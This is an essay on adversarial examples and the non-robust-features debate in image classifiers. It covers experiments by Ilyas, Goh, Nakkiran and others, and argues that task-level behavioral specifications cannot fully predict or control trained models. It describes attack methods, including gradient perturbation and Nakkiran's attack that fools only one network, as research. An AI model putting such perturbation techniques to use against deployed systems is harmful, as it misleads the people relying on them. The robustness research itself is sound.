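# Adversarial examples, non-robust features and the limits of behavioral specifications

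## Adversarial examples, task descriptions and levels of explanation

An adversarial example is an input to a machine-learning model that someone has changed slightly, usually in a way people do not notice, so that the model gives a wrong answer. Most of the research concerns images. In *It Takes Little to Rewrite Perception*, Zhang, Narayan and Sarkar (2026) altered a photograph of a dog, changing no pixel by more than 1.6% of the full range of intensity. Qwen3-VL, a vision-language model (a program that takes pictures and text and answers in text), then described the altered photograph as a tabby cat lying on sunlit stone steps. The steps were in the original photograph, but the tabby came from a second picture that the researchers had chosen as the target.

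They repeated this with 469 pairs of pictures. A pair counted as a success only if the model named the target object, said it was present and said the original object was absent. This happened in 38% of pairs, and in 81% the model at least agreed that the target was present. The researchers had full access to the model's internals and did not require the altered pictures to fool any other model or survive compression. The figures therefore measure how fragile the model is, and a working attack on a deployed product would be harder to achieve.

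Adversarial examples matter for security and for how we specify tasks. "Name the animal in the picture" is an adequate instruction for a person. A model can comply with it on thousands of photographs and then fail on one that looks no different to people, because something the instruction does not mention determined its answer. Some people conclude that even a careful description of what a system should do leaves out details of the trained network that determine what it does, so the description cannot by itself be a complete guide to controlling the system.

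*Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) credits the first observation of adversarial examples to *Intriguing properties of neural networks* by Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), who also coined the name. For every image they tried, they found a barely visible change that made the network wrong. The network labeled every photograph in one randomly picked set of altered images "ostrich". Many of the altered images also fooled networks with a different number of layers or networks trained on entirely separate data, which researchers call transfer. A year later, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) published what became the standard illustration in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. GoogLeNet, an image classifier, labeled a photograph "panda" with 57.7% confidence and an altered copy "gibbon" with 99.3%, according to the caption in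 *Convolutional neural networks*, an overview for radiologists that reprints the picture. *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018) points out that the change was too small for an ordinary 8-bit image file to store.

Goodfellow and colleagues offered an explanation of why tiny changes to an input can greatly change a model's output. A linear model multiplies each of *n* input values by a weight and adds up the results. If every value shifts by a small amount ε, upward where its weight is positive and downward where it is negative, all the shifts push the sum the same way and it rises by ε × *m* × *n*, where *m* is the average size of a weight. A color image 224 pixels square contains 150,528 values, so with ε at 0.007 the sum rises by about 1,050 times *m*. Random shifts of the same size mostly cancel, and typically change the sum by about three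 times *m*.

Designers build deep networks, which are nonlinear overall, from nearly linear parts because those are easier to train, and the paper argues that these parts also make the networks vulnerable. Two results fit this explanation well. A plain linear classifier that told handwritten 3s from 7s with 1.6% error had 99% error under a larger change of this kind. Szegedy and colleagues had already found that a network still classified about half of handwritten digits correctly when random noise made them almost unreadable to people, while adversarial changes less than a tenth as large reduced its accuracy to zero. The arithmetic explains how small changes add up, but not what the weights respond to in the first place, which is the subject of most of the later disagreement.

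### What training asks for

A picture enters a classifier as a list of numbers. The network combines these numbers with its weights, often many millions, to produce a score for each possible label. The weights start out random, so the scores are useless at first. Training uses a collection of images that people have labeled. For each batch of images, it computes a loss, a number that is high when the correct labels received low scores, and adjusts every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss. After enough rounds, the network labels most new pictures correctly, even though no one has programmed in a definition of a dog or any other label.

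The task description and the training objective are easy to confuse. The task description states, in terms people understand, what the system is supposed to do, such as name the animal in a picture. The training objective is the quantity that training optimizes, such as accuracy on a given set of labeled images. In *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, a brief for policymakers, Rudner and Toner (2021) treat the objective as a proxy. The designer wants a model that classifies any image correctly, but the objective amounts to "misclassify as few of these images as possible". They call what the designer wants the ideal specification and the proxy the design specification. They also define a revealed specification, which is what the system does once it is in use.

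The proxy is less specific than what we want in two ways. First, it covers only the images in the collection, or at best images like them. Second, it doesn't take into account how a network recognizes dogs. A network that uses their muzzles and one that uses some faint regularity in the pixels get the same loss if they give the same scores. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that, for a classifier, a tail or a pair of ears is no more natural than any other equally predictive feature. People find ears a good reason to say "dog", but the loss has no term that favors good reasons. Ordinary training also doesn't require resistance to small changes, as Goodfellow and colleagues noted early on, so anyone who wants that has to build it into the procedure.

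People can sometimes see this kind of mismatch. Rudner and Toner describe a résumé-screening tool at Amazon, which developers trained on the résumés of people the company had already hired. The task was to find strong candidates, but the objective was resemblance to past hires, and the model came to mark down phrases such as "women's chess club captain". Engineers took several months to discover this, but once they looked, they could read the offending word. With the dog photograph, a person can compare the two versions side by side and still have no idea what the model responded to.

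### Marr's three levels

Cognitive science has a standard way to distinguish a task from the machinery that performs it. In *Vision* (1982), the neuroscientist David Marr argued that fully understanding an information-processing machine requires three levels of explanation, which he introduced using the example of a supermarket cash register.

The computational level concerns what the machine does and why. The cash register adds rather than multiplies because of what shoppers and shopkeepers expect of a bill: buying nothing costs nothing, the order of the goods does not affect the total, splitting them into piles does not affect it either, and returning an item for a refund cancels its price. Those four rules define addition. The algorithmic level concerns how the machine represents the numbers and what procedure it uses to combine them. For instance, it might use decimal digits and add them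 from the right with a carry. The implementation level concerns what physically carries out the procedure, which could be gears, transistors, or a child with a pencil.

Marr held that the levels are only loosely coupled. The theory of addition is true whatever a cash register is made of, so a shopkeeper can use one without knowing how it works inside. But he also held that some phenomena can be explained only at a lower level. His example was the afterimage a person sees after staring at a light bulb, which comes from the physical mechanism of vision and can't be predicted from an account of what vision is for. He also observed that different algorithms for the same task tend to fail in very different ways when pushed to their limits. A cash register can likewise fail for a reason outside the theory of addition. If it has room for six digits, two of them for cents, it cannot show a bill of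 $10,000, but the theory doesn't specify a number of digits. Applying Marr's scheme to artificial neural networks, He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024) conclude that no single level gives a complete account.

Applying this framework to a trained network is harder than applying it to the cash register. The register was designed to add, and adding is also its task. A network's task can differ from the objective it was trained to satisfy, so one has to decide which belongs at the top level. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) sensibly chooses the training objective, because people wrote it down and know exactly what it is. For a language model, the objective is mainly to predict the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. This led researchers to expect that a model would do better when the correct answer is a common piece of text than when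 it is a rare one, even on tasks where frequency is irrelevant. When they asked GPT-4, a model from 2023, to count the letters in a list, it was right 97% of the time if the answer was 30 and 17% of the time if it was 29, presumably because people write "30" more often. Describing the task only as counting letters would give no reason to expect this gap.

Even so, the training objective explains only part of the network's behavior. An engineer can infer from it that the network may have learned any predictive pattern, but not which patterns it did learn or how it will respond to a photograph altered to exploit them. To find that out, she has to study the network at a lower level of explanation.

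From here on, "implementation" means everything below the task description: the learned representations (the internal activity in which a network encodes its input), the weights, the architecture and, in language models, the tokenization (the rules for cutting text into tokens). Marr used the word more narrowly, for the physical device, and would have placed the representations at the middle level. The broader sense suits trained networks because their algorithms are learned in training, not chosen by an engineer, and exist only in the weights.

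### The argument about specifications and control

A behavioral specification states which outputs are acceptable for which inputs, but not how the system should produce them. An example is "For every photograph in this collection, give the label that most people would give". Much of AI safety works at this level, partly from necessity. The *Singapore Consensus 2026*, a survey of research priorities in the field, reports that scientists still largely do not understand what goals or values, if any, today's leading systems have. It says that much current research therefore takes alignment to mean, in practice, "ensuring that AI behaves as intended".

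In this argument, control means being able to predict and bound what a system does well enough to keep it within intended limits. This is a more everyday notion than the "loss of control" in policy documents, which the *Singapore Consensus 2026* reserves for advanced systems that come to operate outside human control with no clear path to regaining it. A model that mistakes a dog for a cat is not a loss of control in that sense, but someone who relied on it to identify what was in front of the camera failed to predict its behavior.

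With these terms the argument runs as follows.

1. Models use patterns that predict the right answer and that people do not perceive.
2. No task description mentions these patterns.
3. On some inputs, these patterns decide what the model does.
4. So a specification written at the level of the task does not settle or predict the model's behavior on those inputs.
5. So such a specification is not a complete guide to control.

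The step to (4) needs some care, because a specification can determine the right answer without predicting what the model will answer. For the altered photograph, the right answer is still "dog", whatever the model outputs. Rules in general have this limit, as a speed limit does not predict who will speed. But engineers can often use a specification to make predictions once they have checked that a system meets it. After checking that a cash register adds correctly, for example, they can use arithmetic to predict its output without examining the gears. The premises alone do not rule out checking a trained network in the same way, over all the inputs that matter, and (4) would be false for any network that passed.

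The step to (5) depends on the word "complete" and on who chooses the inputs. Szegedy and colleagues described adversarial examples as lying in "pockets" that random sampling around an image would hardly ever find. If nobody is searching for the pockets, and the patterns cause no trouble elsewhere, a task-level specification may be a good guide nearly all the time. But the pockets' rarity offers little protection against an adversary, who does search for them.

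Views of where the errors come from differ on which premises they accept. The data view, which Ilyas and colleagues defend, accepts (1) to (3) more or less as they stand: the patterns are present in the data, they help with prediction, and a model trained only for accuracy will use them. The network view denies that (1) and (3) account for all the errors. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (Crawford, Khanna and colleagues, 2026) argues that some adversarial examples exploit no predictive pattern and are blind spots of one particular set of weights. Someone who holds this view can still reach (4), since task descriptions do not mention weights either.

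The remaining view is that the task was badly stated. People who hold it dispute premise (2), at least as a permanent condition, because they think that people who want a model to ignore changes they cannot see should say so and train for it. Hamrick and Mohamed (2020), in *Levels of Analysis for Machine Learning*, illustrate this kind of reply with DQN, a program that learned to play Atari games. Critics complained that DQN did not really know what a ball or a paddle was. But its goal was to maximize the score, and if people care whether it understands objects, then perhaps discovering objects should be part of the goal. Hamrick and Mohamed add that the complaint could equally be about the implementation, because the type of network inside DQN may be a poor way to represent separate objects. A critic concerned with the implementation will get little from an answer about the goal, and vice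 versa.

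## The view that models follow predictive patterns people do not see

According to the data view, the faint change in an adversarial example alters a pattern that helps predict labels on ordinary pictures as well as altered ones. Ilyas and colleagues call such patterns non-robust features, and use a definition, a mathematical model and a series of experiments to argue that they exist.

### Useful, robust and non-robust features

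Take a task with two possible labels and write the correct label *y* as +1 or −1. A feature is any function *f* that turns an input *x* into a number, for instance one that scores how furry a picture is. Ilyas and colleagues shift and scale every feature so that its average over the data is 0 and its variance is 1, which makes features comparable. They then call a feature useful to degree ρ, a positive number, if

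E[*y* · *f*(*x*)] ≥ ρ.

E means the average over the data distribution, the hypothetical unlimited supply of labeled pictures that the training and test pictures are drawn from. The product *y* · *f*(*x*) is positive when the feature points to the correct label and negative when it points to the wrong one. A useful feature therefore points to the correct label on average, though it may be wrong about many individual pictures.

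To define robustness, someone first has to say which changes to a picture are too small to alter the right answer. The collection of these changes is the perturbation set, Δ(*x*). In the 2019 experiments it contains every change δ up to a fixed length, where length means the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the pixel values. A useful feature is robust if, for some positive γ,

E[min over δ in Δ(*x*) of *y* · *f*(*x* + δ)] ≥ γ.

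The minimum sits inside the average because the adversary picks the most damaging change for each picture separately. A useful non-robust feature satisfies the first inequality for some ρ well above zero but fails the second for every γ of zero or more, so small changes can make its correlation with the label negative. A feature may be robust under one perturbation set and non-robust under a larger one. Since people choose the set to match their own sense of similarity, Ilyas and colleagues regard adversarial examples as a fundamentally human phenomenon.

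Ordinary training makes no such distinction. In their simplified account, a classifier multiplies each feature by a weight *w*, adds up the results with a constant *b*, and answers with the sign of the total. The simplest loss for such a classifier is

−E[*y* · (*b* + Σ *w* · *f*(*x*))].

Multiplying this out gives each feature a contribution of −*w* · E[*y* · *f*(*x*)], which is minus its weight times its usefulness. The minimum over δ does not appear in the loss. At equal weights, a feature with usefulness 0.9 therefore lowers the loss more than one with usefulness 0.7, even if a faint change can reverse the first but not the second. Engineers use more complicated losses in practice, but these too depend only on the network's outputs for the unaltered training pictures.

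Adversarial training uses a different loss, E[max over δ in Δ(*x*) of *L*(*x* + δ, *y*)], where *L* is the ordinary loss on one picture and Δ(*x*) is the set of allowed changes to it. For each picture, the procedure searches for the allowed change that raises the loss most, then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the changed picture. A network that relies on a non-robust feature therefore has a higher loss during training.

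### An example with two numbers

Suppose an input consists of two numbers, *x*₁ and *x*₂, and its label *y* is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The first number has a normal distribution with mean *y* and standard deviation 1. The second has a normal distribution with mean 0.1*y* and standard deviation 0.05. Although *x*₂ is usually much smaller in size than *x*₁, it predicts the label more reliably, because its mean is two standard deviations from zero and the mean of *x*₁ is only one.

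The best linear rule weights each number by its mean divided by its variance. The weights are 1/1 = 1 for *x*₁ and 0.1/0.0025 = 40 for *x*₂, so the rule's prediction is the sign of *x*₁ + 40*x*₂. When the label is +1, this score has a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of about 2.24, and is above zero 98.7% of the time.

If an adversary can shift the input by a total length of 0.2, the most damaging shift is almost entirely in *x*₂, which the rule weights most heavily, and it lowers the score by about 8. The mean score drops from 5 to −3, and the rule is right only about 9% of the time. A rule that uses *x*₁ alone is less accurate without an adversary, at 84%, but the same adversary reduces its accuracy only to 79%.

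By the definitions, *x*₂ has a usefulness of 0.89 and *x*₁ has 0.71. After the worst shift, *x*₁ still has 0.57, while *x*₂ falls to −0.89, so *x*₂ is the better predictor but is not robust. It is a real signal, since *x*₂ alone gives the right answer on 97.7% of fresh inputs. Leaving it out would be a mistake if nobody is going to tamper with the inputs.

### Two measures of distance

This example is a small case of the model Ilyas and colleagues use to prove their theorems. In that model, the inputs have *d* dimensions and each of the two classes has a normal (Gaussian) distribution, with means μ and −μ and a shared covariance matrix Σ, which describes how widely the data spread in each direction. Fitting the model by maximum likelihood gives the rule sign(*x*ᵀΣ⁻¹μ), which has weights of 1 and 40 in the example.

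The limit on the adversary's changes is set in ordinary length, so a shift of 0.2 counts the same along *x*₁ as along *x*₂. The fitted model in effect measures distance in standard deviations (the Mahalanobis distance), so the same shift is 0.2 standard deviations along *x*₁ and 4 along *x*₂. The adversary can therefore strongly affect the model's decision with a small shift in a direction where the data vary very little.

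Their first theorem makes the mismatch exact for an adversary who has no fixed budget but pays a penalty, set by a constant *C*, for making larger changes. The extra loss that this adversary can cause is

Σᵢ (1 + 1/(*C*σᵢ − 1))² − *d*,

where the σᵢ are the variances in the *d* directions and *C* is greater than 1 divided by the smallest of them. For a given total variance, the extra loss is lowest when all the variances are equal, so that the two measures of distance agree up to a constant factor. With the variances of the example, 1 and 0.0025, and *C* at 800, it is about 3.0. Splitting the same total variance equally between the two directions would bring it down to 0.01.

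The loss in this theorem measures how improbable the altered input is under the fitted model. The class means drop out of the formula, so the loss does not give an error rate, and two Gaussians are not a realistic model of photographs. But the fitted model is vulnerable even though its parameters are the true ones, with no overfitting or shortage of data. In a case like this, more data or better optimization would not remove the vulnerability.

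A second theorem describes what training against an adversary does. It leaves the means alone and replaces Σ with

½Σ + (1/λ)*I* + √(Σ/λ + ¼Σ²),

where *I* is the identity matrix and λ gets smaller as the adversary's budget grows. This acts as if the narrow directions were wider than they are, so the rule relies on them less. Applied to the example, with shifts averaging 0.2 in length, the formula changes the weights from 1 and 40 to roughly 1 and 1.8. The resulting rule is right 88% of the time on untouched inputs and 78% of the time under the worst shift of 0.2, against 98.7% and 9% for the original rule.

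A third theorem shows that robust training can bring the gradient, the direction in which the classifier's score rises fastest, closer to the line that joins the two class means. In the example, the angle between them falls from 83 degrees to about 56. Ilyas and colleagues offer this as an explanation for an earlier observation that the gradients of robust networks look more meaningful to people. They also point out that robustness does not always reduce accuracy, and give a distribution on which ordinary training finds an accurate but fragile rule even though a perfectly accurate and perfectly robust one exists.

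### Learning from pictures with the wrong labels

The two-number example was built to have a non-robust feature. Whether photographs have such features is an empirical question, and it is hard to answer because nobody can list the features of a photograph. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues contrast two possibilities in their 2019 reply to critics, *Discussion and Author Responses*. The network may respond to a pattern that doesn't help it classify real pictures, for instance because it overfitted, and the adversary exploits this sensitivity. Or the network may respond to a pattern that does help, which the adversary then reverses. The attack looks the same in both cases, so they trained a second network on a set of attacks to see whether it learned anything about real pictures.

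They used CIFAR-10, a standard collection of photographs 32 pixels square in ten classes, and proceeded as follows.

1. Train an ordinary network on the collection.
2. For each training picture, pick a target class at random.
3. Alter the picture, by a total length of at most 0.5, so that the network assigns it to the target class. Spread evenly over the 3,072 values in the picture, this is less than 1% of the full range for each value.
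4. Label the altered picture with the target class.
5. Train a new network from scratch on the altered pictures and their new labels.
6. Test it on the original test pictures, unaltered and with their correct labels.

To a person, the new training set looks mislabeled. One dog is marked "ship", another is marked "cat", and the visible content has almost nothing to do with the labels. Yet the new network trained on this set classified 63.3% of real pictures correctly, compared with 10% for guessing and 95.3% for training on the original collection. If the alterations had only exploited quirks of the first network, the new network would have learned those quirks and failed on real pictures.

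In a second, harsher version of the experiment, the target is always the class that follows the true one in the list, so every dog is labeled "frog". What people see in the pictures now perfectly predicts these wrong labels. A network that learned what dogs look like would therefore call the dogs in the test set frogs and score close to zero. The network that Ilyas and colleagues trained on this set scored 43.7%.

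| Training set | CIFAR-10 (2019) | CIFAR-10 (2026 rerun by Crawford and colleagues) | Restricted ImageNet (2019) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original pictures and labels | 95.3% | 94.1% | 96.6% |
| Altered pictures, random targets | 63.3% | 62.0% | 87.9% |
| Altered pictures, fixed targets | 43.7% | 33.4% | 64.4% |

Restricted ImageNet sorts larger photographs into nine groups of animals. Its results look even better, but they are harder to interpret than those on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes of equal size. Of the 203 original categories in Restricted ImageNet, 118 are dog breeds, so always answering "dog" would score about 58% on a test set with equal numbers from each category.

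Ilyas and colleagues also measured how much the second network relied on the visible content. They relabeled the test set by the same rule, dog to "frog" and so on, and the network trained on fixed targets agreed with these labels on 16.2% of the pictures. It therefore relied more on the faint patterns than on the visible ones, even though both predicted its training labels. As a control, they made the alterations by attacking an adversarially trained network, which small changes barely affect. A network trained on the resulting pictures relied more on the visible content, agreeing with the true labels on 5.8% of the test set and with the shifted ones on 65.5%.

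These results have held up well. Networks trained on the relabeled sets also scored 55% (random targets) and 44% (fixed targets) on a newer set of test pictures that other researchers collected separately. *A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019), organized by the online journal Distill, reports that two initially skeptical researchers, Gabriel Goh and Preetum Nakkiran, reimplemented the experiment and got it to work. In *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images*, Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026) found the random-target effect in all five sets of medical images they tried.

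This is strong evidence for the first premise of the argument about specifications, at least for image classifiers that learn from labels. Changes too small to alter what a person sees contain information about the labels of new, unaltered pictures, and networks learn to use it. This does not show that every adversarial example works this way. Engstrom and colleagues explicitly leave open the possibility that some are bugs, and Nakkiran constructed some from which a new network learns almost nothing.

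### Leakage, copying and contaminated features

The version with random targets has a loophole. A robust feature is one that small changes cannot reverse, but they can still shift it slightly. Engstrom and colleagues give the example of a feature that is 1 for cats and −1 for dogs. Random labels remove the feature's correlation with the label. If the adversary then shifts the feature by up to 0.1 toward the label each picture will receive, a weak correlation returns, and a new network could learn to distinguish cats from dogs from that correlation without using any non-robust feature.

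In *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019) measured how much of the result leaked robust features could explain. He trained a linear model on the relabeled sets using only ten features from a linear classifier, chosen because their robustness can be proved by calculation. With random targets, the model scored 23.5% on the CIFAR-10 test set, clearly better than guessing. Goh compares this with a total of 88%, but the published total for CIFAR-10 is 63.3%, so the leaked share may be larger than his comparison suggests. He also calls his result a weak lower bound, because nonlinear features might leak more. The control by Ilyas and colleagues is consistent with this, since the random-target set they made from an adversarially trained network still gave 25.2%.

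With fixed targets, Goh's linear model scored 6.8%, which is worse than guessing. This is expected, because the robust features in that set point strongly to the wrong label and a small perturbation can't change that. Engstrom and colleagues accepted the objection to the random targets and said it was one of their reasons for making the fixed-target set. Goh concluded that non-robust features plausibly account for most of the fixed-target result. The fixed-target figure of 43.7% is therefore more reliable than the higher random-target figure of 63.3%.

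Another commenter, Eric Wallace, showed that a network can learn from wrong labels in other settings too. Networks trained on an existing model's mistakes, or on its answers to pictures from an unrelated collection, also did well on the true test set. This suggests that the second network in the relabeling experiment is copying the first through its answers. Engstrom and colleagues replied that it cannot be copying the weights, because the experiment also works when the two networks have different architectures. They agreed that it could be copying the features, which is their own hypothesis, and argued that the copied features work on real pictures only because they are useful there. The reply is sound, but it leaves open how the first network came to use the faint patterns.

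Goh (2019), in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, found a gap in the definition by studying linear features. A linear feature's usefulness under attack is its ordinary usefulness minus a term that grows with the adversary's budget, so he could plot each feature's usefulness against its fragility. Among the main directions of variation in pictures of trucks and frogs, he found none that was both very useful and very fragile. He could build such features by combining many fragile directions that were each slightly informative, which is close to what Ilyas and colleagues have in mind. But mixing a robust, useful feature with a fragile, useless one also produced features that met the definition.

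The problem appears if we add a third number to the earlier example, *x*₃, which is pure noise with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.01. The feature *x*₁ + 100*x*₃ has a usefulness of 0.58, all from *x*₁. An adversary who shifts *x*₃ by 0.2 changes the sum by 20, far more than its original value. The sum therefore meets the definition of a useful non-robust feature, even though the part the adversary manipulates predicts nothing. Engstrom and colleagues conceded that their definition includes such cases, but answered that the fixed-target experiment rules them out. If the attacks had reversed only the useless part, the useful part would have stayed paired with the wrong label, and the new network would have failed on real pictures. The experiment thus supports a stronger claim than the definition can express, and Goh considered a better definition an open problem.

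### Transfer and learning without labels

The data view could also explain transfer. If the patterns are in the data, networks trained on separate samples of the same data should often learn the same ones, and an attack that reverses a pattern in one network should affect the others. Ilyas and colleagues tested this with five architectures. They first trained each on a fixed-target set made by attacking a ResNet-50, a common type of image classifier, and recorded its accuracy on real test pictures. They then measured how often attacks on the ResNet-50 fooled an ordinarily trained network of each architecture. The attacks more often fooled the architectures that had learned more from the relabeled set. Five architectures are limited evidence for a trend, but the relationship also held when an attack counted only if it produced a particular wrong label.

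Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, asked whether the patterns are useful outside supervised learning, where networks learn from labels. They considered three kinds of self-supervised learning, which uses pictures without labels. Contrastive learning trains a network to match two altered copies of the same picture, masked image modeling trains it to fill in missing patches, and diffusion trains it to remove added noise. The researchers then fitted a linear classifier to the network's internal representation and tested it on real pictures. They compared training on robust features with training on non-robust ones, and expressed each score as a fraction of the score from training on the original pictures.

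On Tiny-ImageNet, a collection with 200 classes, supervised learning from non-robust features reached 0.65 of the normal accuracy, while contrastive learning reached 0.07 and diffusion 0.14. Robust features gave between 0.67 and 0.88 with all four methods. The gap was smaller on CIFAR-10, where the worst result was 0.31 for non-robust features and 0.79 for robust ones. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts that suit one method of learning, and that a truly useful feature should help with any method.

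This changes the meaning of "useful". Ilyas and colleagues call a feature useful if it correlates with the label, and a method that never sees labels may well miss such a feature. The training pictures made it especially easy to miss, because each picture in the non-robust set looks like an unrelated photograph and only a faint pattern matches the label. Representing the photograph helps a network fill in missing patches much more than representing the pattern does. Engstrom and colleagues had also said in 2019 that some models may not learn a particular feature even if it is useful.

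Even so, Li and colleagues found that self-supervised networks have non-robust features of their own. When trained on a dataset made by attacking a contrastive network, another contrastive network reached 60% accuracy on CIFAR-10, while a supervised one reached 19%. Attacks also transferred well between supervised networks with different architectures but poorly between networks trained by different methods. Part of this barrier was due to the design of the attack. The researchers' standard contrastive attack left a supervised classifier at 70% accuracy and a simplified version left it at 33%, though a direct attack brought it below 1%. Predicting which patterns a network will respond to therefore requires knowing its training method as well as its training data.

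### Errors on unaltered pictures

A feature that is right more often than not is still sometimes wrong, even without an adversary. In the two-number example, the full rule is right and *x*₁ alone is wrong on about 15% of inputs. On about 0.5%, *x*₁ alone is right and the full rule is wrong because *x*₂ is misleading. If photographs contain useful non-robust features, robust networks should occasionally classify unaltered pictures correctly where ordinary networks fail.

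Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Jammers*, looked for such cases among the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, a dataset with a thousand classes. On 10.0% of them, an ordinary ResNet-50 was right and its adversarially trained counterpart was wrong. The reverse was true of 4.3%. Across the convolutional networks they tested, the share of images that only the adversarially trained version got right ranged from about 3.6% to 5.3%.

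They attribute these errors to fine detail that misleads the ordinary network. When they filtered out the finest detail, the ordinary network correctly labeled 31.8% of these pictures. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because they had selected pictures that the network got wrong, so any change could only help. A trivial change had a similar effect: cropping 2% off the edges removed 738 of the 2,140 pictures from the group, while 873 others joined it. Many of these may be borderline pictures.

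Another experiment by Zhang and colleagues is evidence against the simple view that non-robust features are separate signals, like *x*₂, that carry the same meaning wherever they occur. They transplanted the fine detail of a misclassified picture onto one that the network classified correctly, and the wrong label transferred in only 0.17% of cases. The errors depended on how the fine detail lined up with the rest of the picture, and also on the network, since different architectures misclassified largely different pictures.

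### Filtering the training data through a robust network

If the problem is non-robust features in the data, it should be possible to remove them. Ilyas and colleagues also tried this. They trained a robust network by adversarial training and treated the activity in its next-to-last layer as its features. For each training picture, they took another picture at random and adjusted its pixels over a thousand small steps until it produced nearly the same activity in that layer as the training picture. They gave the result the training picture's label. Because the starting picture was random, anything the robust network did not use should no longer correlate with the label. They call the resulting collection a robustified dataset. Doing the same with an ordinary network gave a non-robust dataset, in which the pictures still look mostly like their random starting points.

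They then trained new networks on both sets without an adversary. In 2026, Crawford and colleagues repeated the experiment with an attack that limits the change to each pixel value instead of the total length of the change.

| Training on CIFAR-10 | 2019: unaltered | 2019: length 0.25 | 2019: length 0.5 | 2026: unaltered | 2026: 3/255 per value | 2026: 8/255 per value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
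| Ordinary, original data | 95.3% | 4.5% | 0.0% | 94.1% | 3.7% | 0.7% |
| Adversarial, original data | 90.8% | 82.5% | 70.9% | 87.8% | 83.2% | 61.6% |
| Ordinary, robustified data | 85.4% | 48.2% | 21.9% | 84.5% | 42.2% | 2.0% |
| Ordinary, non-robust data | 87.7% | 0.8% | 0.0% | 81.5% | 3.4% | 2.0% |

In 2019, the robustified data gave the new network a good deal of robustness against the weaker attack, though much less than adversarial training did. Engstrom and colleagues concluded that the training method alone could not explain the fragility, because the same architecture and ordinary training method produced a fragile network on one dataset and a fairly robust one on another. They added that they did not mean that the dataset alone explained it either.

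In the rerun, accuracy against changes of up to 8/255 per value was 2.0% with the robustified data and 61.6% with adversarial training. The non-robust data also gave 2.0%, so the filtering had no benefit at this strength. These attacks are considerably stronger than the earlier ones. Changing every value in a CIFAR-10 picture by 8/255 produces a change with a total length of 1.74, compared with 0.65 for 3/255. Against the smaller changes, the robustified data still raised accuracy from 3.7% to 42.2%. The two sets of results are therefore compatible, but the name "robustified" overstates the gain in robustness.

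Li and colleagues had already found similar weaknesses. They tested a supervised network trained on a robustified dataset with AutoAttack, a suite of attacks designed to avoid overstating robustness, and measured about 12% accuracy against changes of 4/255. Their results also depended heavily on routine choices. In one comparison, randomly flipping and cropping the images during training raised robust accuracy from 8% to 19%, but raised accuracy on unaltered images only from 78% to 82%.

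Crawford and colleagues considered whether the robustified network failed because of model-specific flaws, which filtering the data would not remove. By their own measure, few of the successful attacks at 8/255 exploited such flaws. Most manipulated predictive patterns, so non-robust features had somehow come back. To check, they used the new network to filter the data a second time. The resulting pictures looked mostly like their random starting points, as they do when an ordinary network does the filtering.

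Their explanation is that a robust feature can be made up of many non-robust ones. A robust network may recognize a dog by combining hundreds of faint cues so that no small change can upset the result. The filtered pictures contain all of those cues, and a new network trained on them without an adversary can use a few of the cues instead of the robust combination. The features a network learns depend on how it processes its input as well as on the dataset.

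## The view that the errors come from the particular network

Suppose an engineer finds an altered photograph that fools her network. She then trains a second network with the same data, architecture and training objective, changing only the random starting weights. If the second network labels the altered photograph correctly, the task, data and objective cannot fully explain the first network's error, because both networks shared them, so the explanation has to include the first network's weights.

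The strongest argument for the network view is that training scores a network only on the training pictures, and very many settings of the weights do well on those. Two such settings can agree on nearly every real photograph and still disagree on slightly altered versions that weren't used in training. Chance partly determines which setting a network ends up with. An error that depends on the setting is a fact about implementation in the strictest sense, because someone who knew everything about the task, the data and the architecture could not predict it without examining the trained network.

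### Adversarial examples that fool only one network

In *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, Nakkiran (2019) found a way to produce such errors deliberately. He trained one ResNet18, a smaller relative of the ResNet-50, on CIFAR-10 as the network to attack, and ten more from different random starting weights. The standard attack, projected gradient descent, takes a series of small steps that make the target label more likely, while staying within a set distance of the original picture. Nakkiran suspected that these steps also add real features of the target class. Pushing a picture of a dog toward the label "plane", for instance, might make it slightly bluer, because planes usually appear against the sky.

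He therefore changed the quantity that the attack minimizes to

*L*(*f*, *x*, target label) + average over *i* of *L*(*fᵢ*, *x*, true label),

where *f* is the attacked network, the *fᵢ* are the ten others and *L* is the loss. The first term is low when the attacked network gives the target label, and the second is low when the other ten still give the right one. Adding real features of a plane would raise the second term, since the other networks respond to those features too. The attack has to find a change that affects only the one network.

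Nakkiran then tested the altered pictures on a newly trained ResNet18 that was not used to make them. He also repeated Ilyas and colleagues' fixed-target experiment, in which every altered picture of a dog is labeled "frog".

| Limit on the change | Attack | Fools the attacked network | Fools a new network | After training on the altered pictures: accuracy on real pictures | After training on the altered pictures: agreement with the shifted labels |
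|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 per value | Standard | 99.6% | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| 8/255 per value | Nakkiran's | 98.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |
| Total length 2.5 | Standard | 99.9% | 82.5% | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Total length 2.5 | Nakkiran's | 99.3% | 1.7% | 2.8% | 70.8% |

Nakkiran's examples fool the attacked network almost every time but almost never fool a new one. Training a new network on them also teaches it nothing useful about real pictures. The network trained this way learned from what people can see, so it called real dogs frogs and scored well below the 10% expected from guessing. These flaws are common, since he found one for nearly every picture within the same limits as the standard attack. He concluded that whether adversarial examples are features or bugs depends on how one looks for them.

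In a second demonstration, Nakkiran built a dataset that has no fragile pattern to learn. Every picture is entirely black or entirely white, apart from random noise of up to 0.1 in each pixel, on a scale where black is −1 and white is +1. One label in ten is wrong. A simple linear rule separates the two classes and withstands changes of up to 0.9 per pixel. He trained a ResNet18 on 10,000 of these pictures until it fitted 99.9% of the labels, including the wrong ones. A change of 0.01 per pixel then reversed its answer on almost every test picture. A network he stopped training after one pass through the data was still robust. The fragility here comes from overfitting. To fit the wrong labels, a network has to give opposite answers to nearly identical pictures, so its output must change very steeply in places.

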